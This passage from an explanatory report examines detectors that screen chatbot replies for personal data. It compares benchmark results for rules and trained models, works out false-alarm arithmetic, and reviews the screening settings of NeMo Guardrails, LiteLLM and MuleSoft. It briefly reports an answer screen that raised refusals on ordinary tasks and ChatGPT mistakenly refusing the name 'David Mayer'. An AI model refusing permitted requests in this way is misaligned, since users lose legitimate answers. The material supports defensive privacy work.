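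That is fast enough for chat. But in the complete system, the trained model mainly finds names and addresses, while fixed rules find phone numbers, card numbers and other structured identifiers. The system would therefore use a pattern filter to look for Dana's phone number, even if the number were written in words.

The test results suggest that this division of labour isn't always best. Minko and colleagues created PII-Bench, a set of 1,810 synthetic Russian texts, and counted a detection only if its type and boundaries were exactly right.

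| Type | Rules, F1 | Largest model alone, F1 | Smaller model alone, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 60.4% | 87.2% | 21.8% |
| Passport number | 49.6% | 60.6% | 18.8% |
| Card number | 95.5% | 69.4% | 19.8% |
| Email address | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rules did much better on card numbers, but the largest model did better on phone and passport numbers. Each type has only 70 examples, and some errors may be boundaries that are off by a character. Even so, the largest model's 27-point lead on phone numbers is a good reason to try it together with the rules.

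On SPY's legal questions, the three models found between 87% and 90% of phone numbers, compared with 68% for Presidio. This is some evidence that the models handle more variety than Presidio's patterns do, although SPY doesn't report results for altered numbers separately.

The link to model output is weaker than the design suggests. Minko and colleagues describe the main task as screening requests, including personal data users type in, and much of PII-Bench imitates customer service text from banks, phone companies and similar businesses. Even in the half of the benchmark meant to be realistic, 58% of texts contain personal data, so a detector's precision there may not hold for model replies.

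The only direct comparison between requests and replies concerns harmful content. On a multilingual safety benchmark, the largest model had an F1 of 72% on requests and 59% on replies. Judging whether a reply is harmful is a different task from finding a phone number, so the same drop may not occur for personal data. Minko and colleagues trained the models on texts of at most 384 tokens and expect weaker results on very long ones.

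### One million replies

A worked example shows how much the base rate matters. Suppose a chatbot writes one million replies, and assume that:

- one reply in 1,000 contains memorised personal data
- the detector catches 67% of those replies
- it wrongly flags 1% of the others.

The first figure is a guess. The second is close to Privacy Filter's recall on digits written as words, and the third is the false alarm rate Roblox measured for its classifier on its own test set. No single detector has produced all these results on model replies.

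With these inputs, 1,000 replies contain memorised data. The detector catches 670 and misses 330. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 other replies, so only about 6% of its 10,660 alarms are correct. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 670 | 330 | 9,990 | 6% |
| Recall of 95% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
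| False alarms on 0.1% of other replies | 670 | 330 | 999 | 40% |
| Memorised data in 1 reply in 100 | 6,700 | 3,300 | 9,900 | 40% |
| Memorised data in 1 reply in 10,000 | 67 | 33 | 9,999 | 0.7% |

Better recall protects more people but barely changes the share of alarms that are correct. Under the original assumptions, at least half of the alarms would be correct only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one in 1,500 harmless replies.

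Some detectors can get close to that on real chats. Hsu and Berlin limited false alarms to 0.1% of conversations and also tried a looser limit of 0.25%. At the looser limit, their own tagger found 99% of the card numbers in their relabelled version of AI4Privacy, a GLiNER2 model found 82% and NVIDIA's GLiNER model found 71%. They didn't test altered numbers separately, and recall on those could be much lower at such strict settings.

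Real chats also contain genuine personal data. In one version of the test, Hsu and Berlin limited all flags, right or wrong. They noted that this disadvantages detectors with higher recall, because flags on genuine identifiers use up part of the allowance. The problem is harder for an output screen meant to catch only memorised data. If it flags a user's own phone number in a cover letter, it has correctly recognised a phone number, but the user still gets a worse letter. The 1% in the example could therefore be too low even for a detector that rarely makes mistakes.

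Manually reviewing all 10,660 alarms at 30 seconds each would take about 89 hours for every million replies. Automatic masking would need no reviewers, but it would remove some text from about one harmless reply in 100.

### Adding a second detector

Two detectors used together can find more than either one alone, but their separate recall figures don't show how much more. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's test, Presidio found 70.0% of the card numbers in messy text and Qwen2.5-3B found 54.3%. Their combined recall depends on how many of the numbers both miss.

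| Overlap between the misses | Missed by both | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen misses everything that Presidio misses | 300 | 70.0% |
| The misses are independent | 137 | 86.3% |
| No number escapes both | 0 | 100% |

The middle row is the product of the two miss rates (0.300 × 0.457 = 0.137), which is correct only if the misses are independent, an assumption made for convenience. Presidio and Qwen tended to miss card numbers for different reasons, so their misses may overlap less than they would if they were independent. Two context detectors trained on similar text would probably share more of their misses.

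Adding a second detector also adds false alarms. If it has the same recall and false alarm rate as the first, and their errors are independent, the two together catch 891 of the 1,000 cases instead of 670, but false alarms rise from 9,990 to about 19,880. That is about 45 more false alarms for each additional case caught.

Requiring both detectors to agree would instead cut false alarms to about 100, but the pair would catch only 449 cases. If one of the two were a pattern filter, the pair would also miss every number written in words, which is where a second detector is most useful.

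A slower, more accurate model can instead review the first detector's alarms. If it kept 95% of the correct alarms and rejected 90% of the false ones, about 637 real cases and 999 false alarms would remain, so about 39% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The second model would need to read only about 1% of replies. The 330 cases that the first detector missed would not reach it, so the first detector should have high recall.

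Minko and colleagues tested a related setup for detecting harmful content, in which a small model passes uncertain cases to a model with 8 billion parameters. Passing on 35% of replies raised F1 from 49% to 65%. The larger model had an F1 of 79% when it checked every reply.

A language model can also screen answers according to what a particular user is allowed to know. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested this on assistants that remember earlier sessions and might reveal a sensitive connection between facts. GPT-5.6 Terra received the assistants' answers and a description of what they were permitted to disclose. It could delete exact passages, or replace an answer with a refusal if nothing useful was left. This suppressed the disclosures the test measured but increased refusals on ordinary tasks. A screen for memorised data rarely has such a clear description of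 what is permitted.

### What products do with replies

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can screen users' messages, the model's replies and documents retrieved for the model. Operators can use a GLiNER model, Presidio or a commercial service called Private AI to detect personal data, and can either block text that contains it or mask the personal data. Masking with GLiNER turns "Hi John" into "Hi [FIRST_NAME]".

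The operator also chooses which types of data to look for in users' messages and which to look for in the model's replies. In NVIDIA's sample settings for blocking, the software checks users' messages for names and Social Security numbers but checks replies only for email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. An operator who copied those settings would check replies for Dana's phone number but not for her name.

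LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to many companies' models, uses Presidio. According to LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking*, an operator can choose whether to mask or block each type of data and set a minimum confidence score for each. Without a minimum, the software keeps every detection, however low its score. In one of the manual's examples, Presidio labels a postcode as a US driver's licence.

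The settings are easy to misread. The quick-start example checks only the text going to the model. Another setting, `output_parse_pii`, restores the user's own details in replies. Despite its name, it does not screen replies. If a user gives the name Jane Doe, the software can replace it with a placeholder before the model receives the message, then restore it in the answer. This protects the user's details from the model's provider but does not catch personal data the model has memorised.

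MuleSoft's *LLM PII Detection Policy* describes software that uses patterns to find email addresses, Social Security numbers, card numbers and phone numbers. Operators can add their own patterns. The software can reject a user's request, but it only logs what it finds in a reply, so the user still receives the data.

Logging alone doesn't protect Dana, but it leaves harmless replies unchanged. It could also help an operator estimate how often replies contain personal data before turning on a stricter screen. The log needs protection, because MuleSoft's default setting for requests records detected values in full.

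These manuals explain what the software can do but give no recall or false alarm rates for model replies. They also don't mention decoding Base64 before the search, which OpenAI Guardrails offers as an option. MuleSoft's patterns allow several separators in a Social Security number, but an operator would have to write a pattern to catch numbers written in words.

OpenAI also had trouble with screening in late 2024, when users found that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". Asking for the name produced an error message and ended the chat (Cuthbertson, 2024, *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*). The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had fixed the problem for that name, but that several others still triggered the error.

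OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database. The company later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". OpenAI didn't explain how the tool worked, but it behaved as one would expect a list of blocked names to behave.

With a list like this, the operator decides in advance whom to protect, which solves one problem context detectors have. But many people can share a name. A New York Times headline listed in the AI Incident Database describes David Mayer as a dead professor, and a filter that matches only the name would block answers about him and every other David Mayer. A phone number is usually safer to list, since far fewer people share one.
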